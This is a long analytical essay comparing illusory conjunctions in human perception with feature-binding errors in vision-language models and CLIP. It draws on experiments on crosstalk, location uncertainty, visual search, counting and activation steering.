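A scene with a red square and a blue circle could be recorded on paper in three ways. If each object has its own envelope, with one slip for its colour and one for its shape, a slip can get lost, but the square's red can't end up with the circle. If each object has a single card listing both its colour and its shape, and all the cards lie in one tray, someone may pick up the wrong card, but no card will have "red circle" on it. If all the colour slips are in one tray and all the shape slips are in another, someone who draws a slip from each can easily produce a red circle.

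A swap therefore requires that an object's features be separable and that different objects share something, even if only the process that selects their features. A single error can be evidence of both division and sharing, because the division is among the features of one object and the sharing is between objects.

Feature integration theory involves both separation and sharing. Colour and orientation have separate maps, which is the division Treisman emphasised. But the map for red represents every red object in the scene, and all the objects compete for the same attention. Without this sharing, separate maps would not cause binding errors. If each object had its own colour map and shape map, the system would only need to keep track of which maps belonged together.

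Reynolds and Desimone start from the same two ingredients but emphasize the other one. They describe the binding problem as a necessary consequence of large receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the scene it responds to, and in the inferior temporal cortex it can cover the whole centre of vision. If every neuron responded only to one small place, the brain could match colours to shapes by pairing neurons that respond to the same place. Neurons with large receptive fields lose the information about place, as the square neuron does in Rosenblatt's example.

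When Reynolds and Desimone placed two stimuli in the receptive field of a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, the neuron's response was a weighted average of its responses to each stimulus alone. When the monkey attended to one stimulus, the influence of the other almost disappeared. On their account, attention prevents swaps by temporarily giving one object sole use of neurons that several objects share, whereas Treisman holds that it does so by bringing an object's separate features together. Either mechanism would work, because a swap requires both separate features and shared neurons.

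The same analysis applies to CLIP, although its features are separated at a different point. The probes show that each encoder preserves the pairing of colour and shape. In the six-part example, the comparison separates them, because only the parts for individual features affect the score. Both objects also contribute to one vector, so the comparison adds up matches across the whole scene, whether or not they come from the same object.

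The two readings of binding errors can therefore accept the same mechanism. Someone who calls the system fragmented is pointing to its failure to keep red and square together, while someone who says it has a single medium is pointing to its failure to keep the square and the circle apart. Neither description refutes the other, and counting swaps can't show which is right.

### Joined wrongly or never joined

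Defenders of unity can reply that a person who mistakenly sees a red circle has still combined a colour and a shape into one object. On this view, the illusory conjunction shows that the system can integrate features, even though it combined the wrong ones. Feature integration theory partly supports this reply, because it includes a step that joins features, and Treisman and Gelade held that people don't consciously perceive a shape with no other features attached.

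The reply requires that people perceive a wrongly joined object, not just report one. Someone who noticed some red and an N, but had no sense of how they were related, might well answer "yes" when asked about a red N. The difference between 35% and 22% false alarms is compatible with this, as are answers that name a colour and a letter together, since the task asked for answers in that form.

Prinzmetal's own first experiment provides better evidence that people sometimes form the object. He showed twelve people rows of circles for an average of 80 milliseconds and asked whether any circle contained a plus sign. When one circle contained a vertical line and another a horizontal line, they wrongly reported a plus 18.5% of the time, compared with 6% when both lines had the same orientation. False alarms were also more common when the two lines belonged to the same row (22%) than when they belonged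 to different rows (15%), although the lines were in the same places. Merely noting that a vertical and a horizontal line were present could explain the first difference, but it should not produce the second. Five of the twelve also volunteered that they had sometimes seen more than one plus or more than two lines, which no display contained.

Other human errors look more like a failure to join features. R.M. reported a yellow X, but he also told the researchers that "the color is floating off to one side", which describes a colour that belongs to no object. In *The eye that binds*, Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019) discuss an experiment by Vul and Rich in which people had to report one coloured letter from an array. When the cue to the right letter was noisy, errors about the colour and errors about the letter were uncorrelated. People were as likely to take the colour and letter from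 different items as from the same item. They seem to have sampled each feature separately from the area near the cue, without drawing on a representation of a joined object.

For networks, the form of the answer is even less informative. A model that writes "a red circle" is following English word order, and it would do so even if it had only a list of colours and shapes to choose from. CLIP doesn't produce a description in the caption test. Its score of about 50% could mean that it rates the captions almost equally, or that it rates one much higher but is wrong half the time.

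The work on CLIP's vectors makes the first explanation more likely. Probes of the image vector nearly always find the correct attribute for each object, and edits to the vector have the effects expected if it represents the correct objects. If the vector had represented a red circle that the scene didn't contain, these tests would have failed. Each encoder has joined the features correctly, but the comparison of their vectors doesn't use that information. This fits neither the unity side's reply nor the view that the features are still separate.

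Errors by models that generate text are harder to classify. When Xu and colleagues asked for the colour of the leftmost car, a model gave the colour of its neighbour. The model may have attached the wrong colour to the right car, or it may have picked out the wrong car and reported that car's colour correctly. In the second case, its only binding error was between a car and a position. Asking for two properties of the leftmost car would help to separate these possibilities. A model that had picked the wrong car would tend to give both properties of the same neighbour, while a model that had misplaced only the colour would get the other property right.

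Guessing from unbound features would produce a different pattern of errors from representing the wrong combination. Suppose a model is shown a red square and a green circle, then asked in separate conversations what colour the circle is and what shape the red thing is. If it has represented a red circle, it should answer "red" and "circle". If it represents only which features are present and guesses evenly, it should get the second question wrong in only half the cases where it gets the first wrong. The test would also need a scene with a green square and a red circle, because a model that associates red with circles would give the same two wrong answers in the original scene.

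## The case that the errors settle neither question

The arguments for unity and for fragmentation both infer a network's layout from the mistakes it makes when describing two objects. Psychologists have drawn similar inferences from people doing two tasks at once. People usually get slower or less accurate at one or both tasks, and the standard explanation was that the tasks draw on a common pool of mental resources too small to fully supply both.

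The psychologist David Navon criticized this explanation in *Resources* (1984). He argued that many effects credited to limited resources are just as likely without them, and that even three tests reputed to be more diagnostic than the rest hold only under severe constraints. He also objected that the idea reinforces itself, because interference between two tasks is both explained by a shared resource and taken as evidence for it. Navon would tolerate this circularity if the idea explained and predicted a wide range of results, but otherwise the idea might be "excess baggage".

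The argument for a single medium risks the same circle if the only evidence that objects share a store is that they interfere.

### A crossed telephone line

Navon's alternative was outcome conflict, in which one task produces something that disturbs the other. *The Role of Outcome Conflict in Dual-Task Interference* (Navon and Miller, 1986) compares it to crosstalk between telephone calls. Even when there are enough lines for every caller, the current in one wire can induce a signal in the next.

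They tested the idea on 42 students and wrote a report that became a journal article in 1987. Each display was a cross of up to four words. The students had to say whether one arm of the cross (the horizontal, for instance) contained a boy's name and whether the other arm contained a city. Sometimes a city such as CHICAGO appeared in the arm for boys' names, so it was the wrong kind of word for the name question and in the wrong place for the city question.

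When the students were doing both tasks, a misplaced city name delayed their answer about the city arm by 212 milliseconds, compared with a neutral word like TABLE. When they had only the city question to answer and could ignore the other arm, the delay was 12 milliseconds, which could be chance. (These figures average over both tasks, so they include boys' names in the city arm.)

A resource theorist could reply that CHICAGO makes the search for boys' names harder, leaving fewer resources for the search for cities. This reply is testable because Navon and Miller also measured how much each kind of word slowed a search when people did only that search.

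| Word in the arm for boys' names | Delay to the search for boys' names, done alone | Delay to the city answer, when doing both |
|---|---|---|
| Girl's name | 247 ms | 227 ms |
| City | 84 ms | 212 ms |
| State or country | 26 ms | 85 ms |

City names added only about a third as much difficulty to the search for boys' names as girls' names did, yet they delayed the other answer almost as much. State and country names barely affected the search for boys' names but still delayed the city answer. So the interference depends both on how hard the search is and on whether a word in one arm resembles what the person is looking for in the other.

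Navon and Miller grant that both tasks use the same mental dictionary to recognise words, but they deny that the tasks compete for it. In their view, each word is recognised at full strength, but one recognised word interferes with the decision about another. Similarly, a network might represent the square and the circle equally well but sometimes take the square's red as the answer to a question about the circle. It would have enough space for both objects, and they would need to interact only at the decision.

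Outcome conflict explained only part of the slowdown from doing two tasks at once. Answers took 2,025 milliseconds with two tasks and 1,107 with one, even when the word in the other arm was neutral. Navon and Miller suspected that people were partly doing the tasks in turn to avoid conflicts, but conceded that it was hard to tell whether competition for resources also contributed.

Resource theorists can answer the charge of circularity with successful predictions. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, divides the single pool of resources into several, separating perception from action, spatial from verbal processing, and hearing from vision. His model predicts the interference between two tasks by adding a score for their difficulty to a score for how far they need the same resources. Across nine combinations of road and display in a driving simulator, it accounted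 for 98% of the variation in how much a second task disrupted drivers' responses to hazards. It predicted lane keeping poorly, which Wickens attributes to drivers giving that task priority and to the model's omission of peripheral vision. He also accepts that confusion between the elements of two tasks, such as two sets of digits, causes interference unrelated to resources.

A trade-off is better evidence of a common supply than interference alone. Gopher, Brickner and Navon (1982), in *Different difficulty manipulations interact differently with task emphasis*, had six men follow a moving target while typing letters. Changing the priority of the tasks had a large effect on performance in both, and the researchers, including Navon himself, concluded that the tasks competed for resources. The comparable result for a network would be that representing one object more accurately makes the others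 less accurate, which a count of swapped colours can't show. Even for human tasks, *Crosstalk, not resource competition, as a source of dual-task costs* (2021) still describes crosstalk and resource competition as difficult to distinguish.

### Knowing the colours but not their owners

A mistaken "red circle" might also be a guess. *Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions* (Ivry and Prinzmetal, 1991) illustrates the usual correction for guessing with 100 imaginary trials. Each display has two letters in different colours, chosen from four, and the viewer reports the colour of one letter, the target. Suppose that 70 answers are right, 20 give the other letter's colour and 10 give a colour that wasn't there. Someone who guesses will name each of the four colours equally often. The 10 reports of the two absent colours therefore imply about 5 lucky right answers and 5 accidental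 swaps, which leaves about 15 of the 20 swaps as true illusory conjunctions.

This correction removes only blind guesses. A viewer might know which two colours were present but not which belonged to the target, and pick one of them at random. The following mixture gives exactly the same totals without a single wrongly joined object:

| What the viewer knew | Trials | Right colour | Other letter's colour | Absent colour |
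|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour was the target's | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The two colours, but not their owners | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Neither colour | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 20 | 10 |

In *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception*, Ashby and colleagues (1996) concluded that the traditional method of detecting illusory conjunctions was fundamentally flawed, and proposed a mathematical model of binding. With such a model, researchers can assign a probability to each possible state of the viewer, calculate how often each state would lead to each answer, and adjust the probabilities to fit the observed answers. In the imaginary experiment, the 10 reports of absent colours imply 20 blind guesses. On the other 80 trials, the viewer registered both colours and gave the right one 65 times, so the estimated probability of correct binding is 65/80, or 81%. It would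 be 100% with perfect binding and 50% with no information about the pairing.

This separates failing to register a colour from failing to assign it to the right letter. It doesn't separate a firm but wrong pairing from a guess, because 15 firm wrong pairings and 30 guesses between two options, about half of them wrong, both give 81%.

Ashby and colleagues attribute binding errors to uncertainty about where features are. In a simple version of this idea, the visual system registers each colour's position with a random error and gives the left-hand of two letters whichever colour seems further left. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the probability of a swap when the letters are a distance d apart is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −d/(s√2). This is 24% when the letters are one standard deviation apart, 8% at two and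 2% at three. Ashby and colleagues' own model, also based on location uncertainty, fitted two new experiments better than a model derived from feature integration theory.

If this is what happens, the objects need not interfere with each other's representations. The red of the square would seem just as far out of place without the circle, but there would be no other object to assign it to. Either side could still cite the result. A swap requires the system to misplace colour and shape by different amounts, since otherwise the whole square would seem to move. This suggests that the system locates them separately. But it also has to compare their positions on a common scale, which is a kind of sharing, though a much weaker one than keeping both objects in one store.

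*Illusory conjunctions are an illusion* (Donk, 1999) argues that binding may not fail in these experiments. Someone who sees a red T and a green O and reports a green T may have mistaken the O for the T and reported its colour correctly. In four experiments, Donk changed the usual procedure to distinguish this confusion from faulty binding, and found no sign that faulty binding caused the errors. Two further experiments suggested that confusion could also explain the results of the usual procedure.

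In reply, Prinzmetal and colleagues accepted in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well* (2001) that such confusions occur, but argued that they can't explain many findings. Prinzmetal's illusory plus signs seem to be a good example. No circle in those displays contained a plus, so confusing one circle with another wouldn't produce a plus.

### Colours from the car next door

Wrong answers from vision-language models leave the same possibilities open. Most of the misbindings that Xu and colleagues reported in August 2026 matched a direct neighbour. They tested seven models on 9,580 questions about 1,773 objects in 524 images. They estimated uncertainty by resampling the images 1,000 times, keeping each image's questions together.

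For 4,261 of the questions, they also cropped the photograph around the object being asked about. If the wrong colours come from competing objects, removing those objects should reduce the errors.

| Model | Misbindings from a direct neighbour (95% interval) | Misbinding rate, whole image | Misbinding rate, cropped | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79% (77 to 81) | 34.3% | 15.2% | 19.1 (16.7 to 21.4) |
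| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 81% (79 to 82) | 21.8% | 11.2% | 10.6 (8.6 to 12.5) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 77% (75 to 79) | 20.6% | 15.6% | 5.0 (2.9 to 6.9) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83% (80 to 85) | 14.6% | 12.7% | 1.9 (−0.1 to 3.7) |
| InternVL3-8B | 85% (82 to 87) | 13.6% | 13.4% | 0.2 (−1.7 to 2.1) |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 85% (81 to 88) | 8.9% | 10.0% | −1.1 (−2.7 to 0.4) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78% (74 to 83) | 7.2% | 9.0% | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.2) |

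(The share from neighbours covers all the questions, while the misbinding rates cover only those in the cropping test.)

Given the sizes of the groups, picking one of the other objects at random would select a direct neighbour about 60% of the time. All seven intervals lie well above this, so the errors do favour neighbours. But the questions could account for some of the excess. About a quarter of them mention a neighbour, for example "What color is the car to the right of the red car?", and a model that repeats "red" will match the neighbour's colour. A model that miscounts by one when looking for the third car from the left will also pick a neighbour, much as Donk's viewers may have picked the wrong letter.

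Cropping more than halved the misbinding rate of LLaVA-1.5 and nearly halved that of MiniCPM-V, so the other objects in the picture probably contributed to many of their errors. This fits competition between representations, but it fits location error equally well, because a misplaced colour cannot be assigned to another object when only one is in view. Besides removing the other objects, cropping removed the surroundings and could change the apparent size of the remaining object. Xu and colleagues also had to reword the questions, since "third from the left" does not apply to a picture of one car.

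The errors that remain after cropping are a reason to doubt the original count of misbindings. An answer still counts as a misbinding if it matches another object in the group, even when that object has been cropped out. Some crops include part of a neighbour, but many of these answers are probably ordinary colour mistakes that happen to match. If such mistakes are equally common in whole images, they would make up over two fifths of LLaVA-1.5's misbindings and almost all of InternVL3's.

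For InternVL3, that conclusion would go too far. Its errors matched neighbouring objects more often than chance would predict, and Xu and colleagues show five photographs in which cropping corrected its answer. Cropping must have corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong. Asking the model to list the objects from left to right with their colours before answering helped more, lowering its misbinding rate across all the questions from 14.0% to 9.7%. Part of its difficulty may have been finding the right object. But the same instruction lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 23 percentage points.

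### Distance and similarity

Location error and a shared feature code make different predictions about which objects should swap features. Location error should produce fewer swaps as objects move apart, whereas the swaps from a shared code should depend on how much the objects' codes overlap, as the tensor products described earlier show.

Suppose a network stores a red square and a green circle, each as a colour bound to a shape, and has to report the circle's colour. Let s be the overlap (dot product) between the codes for square and circle, and r the overlap between the codes for red and green. The query returns green + s × red. Comparing this with green gives a score of 1 + sr, and comparing it with red gives r + s. The right answer therefore leads by

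(1 + sr) − (r + s) = (1 − s)(1 − r).

The lead is 0.64 when both overlaps are 0.2, but only 0.16 when both are 0.6, and a little noise can reverse a lead that small. Making the objects' shapes or colours more alike therefore makes a swap more likely. Moving the objects apart has no effect, because the formula doesn't include distance.

The contrast is less clear when a question identifies an object by its position. The network then has to match a code for place, and nearby places may well have similar codes. Here s is the overlap between the codes for two positions, and it falls with distance. Many of Xu and colleagues' questions identify the object by position, so the errors could involve neighbours more often because nearby positions are similar in a shared code for place. They also measure distance only by the objects' order in a row, and they acknowledge that they would need the actual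 spacing and overlap to separate order from physical closeness.

Ivry and Prinzmetal tested the effect of colour similarity directly by showing twelve students two coloured letters for about 90 milliseconds and asking for the colour of one. After the correction for guessing, the students gave the other letter's colour on 14.6% of trials when the two colours were similar, such as green and blue, and on 8.1% when they were dissimilar, such as green and red. This difference is hard to explain as confusion between letters, because a similar colour shouldn't make an O look more like an X.

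But the correction exaggerates the difference. If the other letter is blue, someone who misperceives a green letter as blue seems to have made a swap. The correction misses this error because it relies on reports of the absent colours, red and orange. If the other letter is red, the same misperception counts as a report of an absent colour and lowers the estimate of true swaps. Ivry and Prinzmetal knew that misperception could look like a similarity effect, and ran another experiment with colours that were easier to see. Reports of absent colours fell below 1%. True swaps still occurred on 25.6% of trials with similar colours and 22.1% with dissimilar ones, a smaller but statistically significant difference.

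The same experiment suggested an effect of distance. Swaps occurred on 21% to 26% of trials when the target was next to a letter of the other colour, but on only 13% when a letter of its own colour separated the two. The arrangements also differed in the target's position and the number of letters in each colour, so the difference may not be due to distance alone. Even a real effect of distance would not rule out overlapping codes, since a system can use them and also register positions imprecisely.

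Treisman and Schmidt found that colours moved as easily between different shapes as between similar ones. This doesn't fit the formula, which predicts more colour swaps between similar shapes. Ivry and Prinzmetal reply that one null result shouldn't settle the matter, and that similarity may matter only within the dimension that moves. Similar colours would then swap more easily regardless of shape.

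An experiment could separate the two causes by varying distance and similarity independently. It would identify the target by its shape, keep the objects the same size, and place a competitor of similar or dissimilar colour near the target or far from it. It would also include displays without blue, to measure how often a model outputs "blue" for a green circle anyway. If location error is the only cause, swaps should disappear at large distances, even between similar objects. If a shared code is the only cause, similarity should increase swaps by about the same amount at every distance. If similarity matters only for nearby objects, location error might still explain the result, because people tend to group similar things and, as Prinzmetal's plus signs showed, features move more easily within a group.

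Savietto and colleagues tested how similarity affects vision-language models. Even a similarity effect at every distance would be evidence for a shared code, not for a shared store.

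## Do the errors follow the features that objects share?

Almost any theory predicts that a network will describe twenty objects less accurately than two. If the network uses a shared code, it should also make more mistakes when the objects have colours or shapes in common, even if the number of objects stays the same. If it uses a strictly conjunctive code, like the panel with one lamp for each combination, shared features should make no difference.

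### A green L among red Ls and green Ts

In 2024, Campbell and colleagues tested this with visual search, the task Treisman had used with people. They showed GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 images with 4 to 50 distractors (objects other than the target). Half the images also contained the target, so guessing would be right half the time. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models were right every time, however many red circles there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, identifying it required both colour and shape. Accuracy was then about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The pattern was the same for scenes of three-dimensional spheres and cubes.

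So the number of objects can't be the whole explanation. But the two searches differed in more than the need for binding. The question in the easy search was whether the image contained any green shapes, which a model could answer from a list of colours alone. The easy images also had one kind of distractor, while the hard ones had two.

Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, asked GPT-4o which quarter of an image contained a single 2 among up to 99 5s, or a single 5 among 2s. When the target had a colour of its own, accuracy averaged 85% and didn't fall as the researchers added digits. It did fall when only the combination of colour and shape identified the target. But it also fell when all the digits were the same colour, so there was no second colour to misplace. The correlation between accuracy and the number of distractors was about as strong in this single-colour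 condition (−0.27) as in the combination condition (−0.24). Burden and colleagues still count the single-colour condition as a binding task, because a 2 and a 5 consist of similar line segments in different arrangements. They may be right, but the digits may also just be hard to tell apart.

A search can be hard without requiring binding. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave the same images to 1,250 people and three of Google's lighter models, and asked whether there was a plain yellow square among up to 256 objects. The models had an error rate under 5% when the target was the only yellow object. When the distractors were speckled yellow squares, texture alone still set the target apart, but the models missed it about half the time in the largest scenes.

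### Counting identical objects

Campbell and colleagues also asked models to describe and count 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high with up to five objects and dropped sharply with six or more. Accuracy was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, lower when only one of these varied, and lowest when all the objects were identical. The researchers took this as a sign of interference, since objects with more features in common should overlap more in a shared code.

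However, identical objects can't produce an illusory conjunction. If six red squares swap colours, they are still six red squares. A model that reports five has failed to keep the items apart, perhaps by skipping one or merging two.

A shared store could still be responsible. In the four-unit code described earlier, five red squares add up to (5, 0, 5, 0) and six to (6, 0, 6, 0). These vectors differ only in length, so a process that ignores length, as cosine similarity does, can't distinguish them. Adding an object with different features would also change the vector's direction.

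But the models may have lost track of which objects they had already counted. Their instructions were to describe each object before giving the total. The descriptions work as a checklist when the objects are distinct, but writing "a red square" for the fourth time doesn't show which squares are left. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*. They had models count up to eight irregular shapes, and varied separately whether the shapes overlapped and whether each had its own colour. When the shapes overlapped, distinct colours significantly improved the models' accuracy. The researchers argue that models can work through a scene step by step only when they can pick out each object in words.

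A wrong total doesn't even show that the network lost the number. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the correct quantity from Qwen3-VL's vision module and the first 40 layers of its language model with over 99% accuracy. The error arose in the final layers, as the model converted the quantity into an answer. (The probe for photographs estimated the density of objects at each token and added up the estimates. It could get the total right without separating one object from the next.)

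### From a green X to a yellow X

Campbell and colleagues' scene descriptions are a better test, because the objects differ and a model can assign a feature to the wrong object. The same four models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 drawn shapes, or 8 to 12 three-dimensional ones. For each scene, the researchers counted the feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature.

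Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The X and the green triangle share a colour, and the two triangles share a shape. This links the X to yellow through the green triangle. A network that loses track of which object it is describing might therefore report a yellow X. If the yellow triangle were a yellow star, this link would be gone and the objects would no longer form a triplet.

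Errors increased with the number of triplets as well as with the number of objects. Four image generators (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, Parti and Muse) showed the same increase when drawing scenes from descriptions.

This result counts against the purest version of the single-medium view, in which the network adds up features and loses the pairings. Four objects with four different colours and four different shapes form no triplets, but their features allow 24 pairings, and a network that guessed among these would get one object in four right on average. A red square, a red circle, a green square and a green circle form four triplets, because any three of them make one. Yet randomly pairing two reds and two greens with two squares and two circles gives exactly the right scene two times in three. A network that had lost the pairings should therefore do much better on the scene with more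 triplets, but Campbell and colleagues found the opposite. Their result fits better with a network that keeps the pairings but confuses objects with overlapping codes.

Triplets indicate how easily a network might confuse objects, but not how many illusory conjunctions are possible. The second scene already contains all four combinations, so recombining its features can't produce an object that isn't there. The researchers' score doesn't isolate these errors either. They counted the changes needed to correct the model's description, and an omitted triangle adds to that count just as a yellow X does. They also varied the number of triplets by varying the diversity of colours and shapes, so scenes with many triplets tend to contain more objects that look alike. A model might miscount these objects for the same reasons as identical squares.

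One of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons is relevant to triplets, although they designed it to test the effect of variety. In one condition, a scene of 128 objects contained a yellow square, 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares. In another, blue circles replaced about a third of these distractors, which reduced the number sharing a feature with the target from 127 to 85. The models did worse with the blue circles, although they should have done better if errors depended only on overlap with the target. People, who could probably ignore everything blue, did better.

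This is what we would expect if triplets lead to binding errors. A yellow circle and a blue square have no features in common, but a blue circle shares one with each, and swapping their features can produce a yellow square, which was the target. The models did often report a yellow square that wasn't there, though they also did so without the blue circles. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that varied distractors make search harder and that models can't first filter out the blue objects. Their results don't show which explanation is right. The models also tended to give one answer regardless of the image, and such default answers are weak evidence about what a model represented. In three-dimensional scenes that mixed textured yellow cubes with blue cubes and yellow spheres, they almost always answered "absent" and missed up to 79% of the targets.

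### Replacing red with blue inside the network

These experiments estimate overlap from the objects' visible features. Savietto and colleagues measured overlap in the activations of three open models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They looked for concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent a colour, such as red, or a combination, such as a red square.

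They extracted these vectors in three ways. The centroid method averages the tokens of images containing the concept, subtracts the average of all tokens, and scales the result to length 1. The probe method trains a classifier to detect the concept and uses the direction the classifier learns. The PCA-probe method cleans up the 36 probe directions by keeping only their ten main dimensions, because a compositional code needs only 5 + 5 = 10 dimensions to distinguish the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes.

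To check that a model uses these directions, the researchers changed them while it was processing an image. If a and b are the vectors for the old and new concepts, each token h becomes

h′ = h − (h·a)a + (h·a)b.

For example, a token with a component of 5 along "red" loses that component and gains 5 along "blue". This is how Savietto and colleagues got Qwen to describe a red rose as blue.

The tests used 60 photographs for colours, and drawings of several shapes for combinations. Changing a red square into a blue triangle counted as a success only if the model then reported the blue triangle, denied that there was a red square and still recognised a third object.

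| Model | Colour in photographs, centroid | Colour in photographs, PCA-probe | Colour–shape pair, centroid | Colour–shape pair, PCA-probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.7% | 32.2% | 78.1% | 44.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | 88.4% | 92.0% | 35.9% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 95.7% | 16.3% | 75.3% | 17.9% |

The ordinary probes almost never changed a colour–shape pair (0% to 2%), though they detected the pairs in new images with at least 98% accuracy. So a direction that the model doesn't rely on can still accurately indicate what is in the image.

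The centroid vectors for pairs work well in Qwen and Gemma but fail in nearly two thirds of attempts in InternVL, where even the best method fails more than half the time. Because the criterion was strict, the successful attempts still show some control over InternVL's answers. But the high failure rate makes the vectors a less trustworthy measure of how InternVL represents objects.

In all three models, two objects had more similar vectors if they shared a colour or a shape than if they shared neither. If the models use a shared code, we should see this similarity, and it should cause errors.

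### One near miss or forty

To test this, Savietto and colleagues asked the models whether a particular colour–shape combination, such as a purple heart, was present among 2 to 40 distractors. They varied the proportion of near misses, distractors that shared exactly one feature with the target, from none to all. They scored each image by the highest cosine similarity between the target's centroid vector and that of any distractor, then grouped images with similar scores into bins. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, with these correlations across the bins:

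| Model | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.97 | −0.69 |

Similar distractors made the models more likely to miss a target and more likely to report one that wasn't there. A greater tendency to say "yes" would have increased false reports but reduced misses, so the distractors seem to have made it harder to tell whether the target was present.

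These correlations measure how closely the bins follow a trend, not how large the trend is. Suppose accuracy falls in equal steps across ten equal-sized bins, from 95% in the first to 77% in the last. The correlation across bins is −1, but across individual images it is only about −0.17, because most answers are right in every bin and averaging within bins hides the variation from image to image.

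The number of objects might also explain the trend. The highest of forty similarities will usually exceed the highest of two, so crowded scenes could score high just because they are crowded. Savietto and colleagues pooled scenes with different numbers of objects and report no analysis that holds that number constant.

However, the design of their images largely removes this problem. They used the same range of sizes at nearly every proportion of near misses. They also limited most images to four different colour–shape combinations, so a scene with 40 distractors has hardly more distinct similarities than a scene with 4. From the numbers they give, scenes with no near misses averaged 18 distractors, and scenes with at least one averaged about 19. One extra distractor is very unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy.

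But the same design makes the score a crude measure of overlap, because only the most similar distractor counts. A scene with one near miss can score as high as a scene with forty. About a fifth of the images had no near misses, and much of the trend may come from the difference between those images and the rest. That would still be an effect of shared features, but it would be weaker evidence that errors increase steadily with overlap.

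Savietto and colleagues call the false reports illusory conjunctions. If a model sees a purple star and a blue heart and reports a purple heart, it may have recombined their features, but it may also have mistaken the star for a heart. Prinzmetal's comparison of "conjunction" and "feature" displays suggests showing the model purple stars without any hearts and checking whether it reports a purple heart just as often. Savietto and colleagues' images can't easily settle the question, because the team kept the numbers of colour matches and shape matches as equal as possible, so most scenes with near misses contained both.

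In a second task, the models had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most similar to a target colour. The similarity of the concept vectors correlated more strongly with the models' confidence (0.78 to 0.84) than the distance between hues did (0.60 to 0.66). But it was hardly better at predicting which square they chose, with an average of 72% against 70% for hue distance.

### The same number of objects with different features

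Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, kept the number of objects constant and varied how many features they shared. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and the model had to describe the missing one. In the scenes with the most overlap, nine objects covered every combination of three colours and three shapes, or sixteen covered every combination of four colours and four shapes. In the varied scenes, the objects shared far fewer features.

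| Objects | Varied features | Many common features | Many common features, after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

Neither the number of objects nor the spacing of the grid explains the drop from varied to overlapping scenes. The nine-object comparison is flawed, though, because the model could answer correctly on the varied scenes without binding anything. Every object in those scenes had a unique colour and shape, so the missing object had the only colour and the only shape that the caption hadn't mentioned. The sixteen-object comparison is fairer because its varied scenes drew on nine colours and nine shapes, so some features had to repeat there too.

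Assouel and colleagues found that the model's representation of the missing object's location was weaker when objects shared many features. When they replaced this representation with its average from varied scenes with the missing object in the same place, the model recovered about half of the lost accuracy (last column).

Similarity can cause location errors if common features weaken a network's representation of objects' positions, which makes it harder to tell location errors from errors caused by a shared code. Assouel and colleagues don't know why the representation of position gets weaker.

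### Frontier models

Recent models find simple searches much easier. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested six model configurations on finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts. All were perfect when colour alone identified the target. With 32 letters and no unique colour, they differed widely:

| Model | Correct with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
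| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

So the difficulty that Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 isn't a fixed limit of vision-language models. GPT-5.5 seems to avoid it through extra reasoning. When the target was present, it generated about five more reasoning tokens for each additional letter, but no more when colour alone was enough to find the target. Opus 4.8 typically used only about five tokens in total, so a model can succeed without long written reasoning. Success also doesn't show that a model has stopped using a shared code, because the tensor products used one without making errors.

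When the models failed, they nearly always missed a red T that was present. An illusory conjunction should instead have made them report a red T that was absent, which they almost never did. A model that always answered "no" would also score 50%, so GPT-4o's collapse in this test is poor evidence that it was recombining features.

The errors that remain in stronger models don't all involve common features either. When Wick showed Opus 4.8 only vertical bars and asked whether there was a tilted one, it wrongly answered yes on 49 of 100 images. These images had no tilted bars, so the tilt couldn't have come from another object.

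Crowded photographs remain much harder than letters. In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and versions of Gemini multiple-choice questions about one object among an average of about 48 others of the same kind. The best score for attributes in real photographs was only about 53%. Part of the difficulty was identifying the object from descriptions that were long and often referred to other objects. Marking the object in the image instead raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average. Greying out or erasing other objects raised it further, possibly because there was less interference from similar neighbours, but possibly because the object was easier to find.

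### What a divided system would predict

These results support the single-medium reading only in that they suggest objects share a code. Assouel and colleagues' grids and Savietto and colleagues' near misses both show more errors when objects share features and the number of objects is equal or nearly equal. Neither a strictly conjunctive code nor location error that is independent of similarity predicts this. But the objects could use the same code in separate stores. Savietto and colleagues' intervention changes each token separately, so it would work just as well if the square and the circle never occupied the same token.

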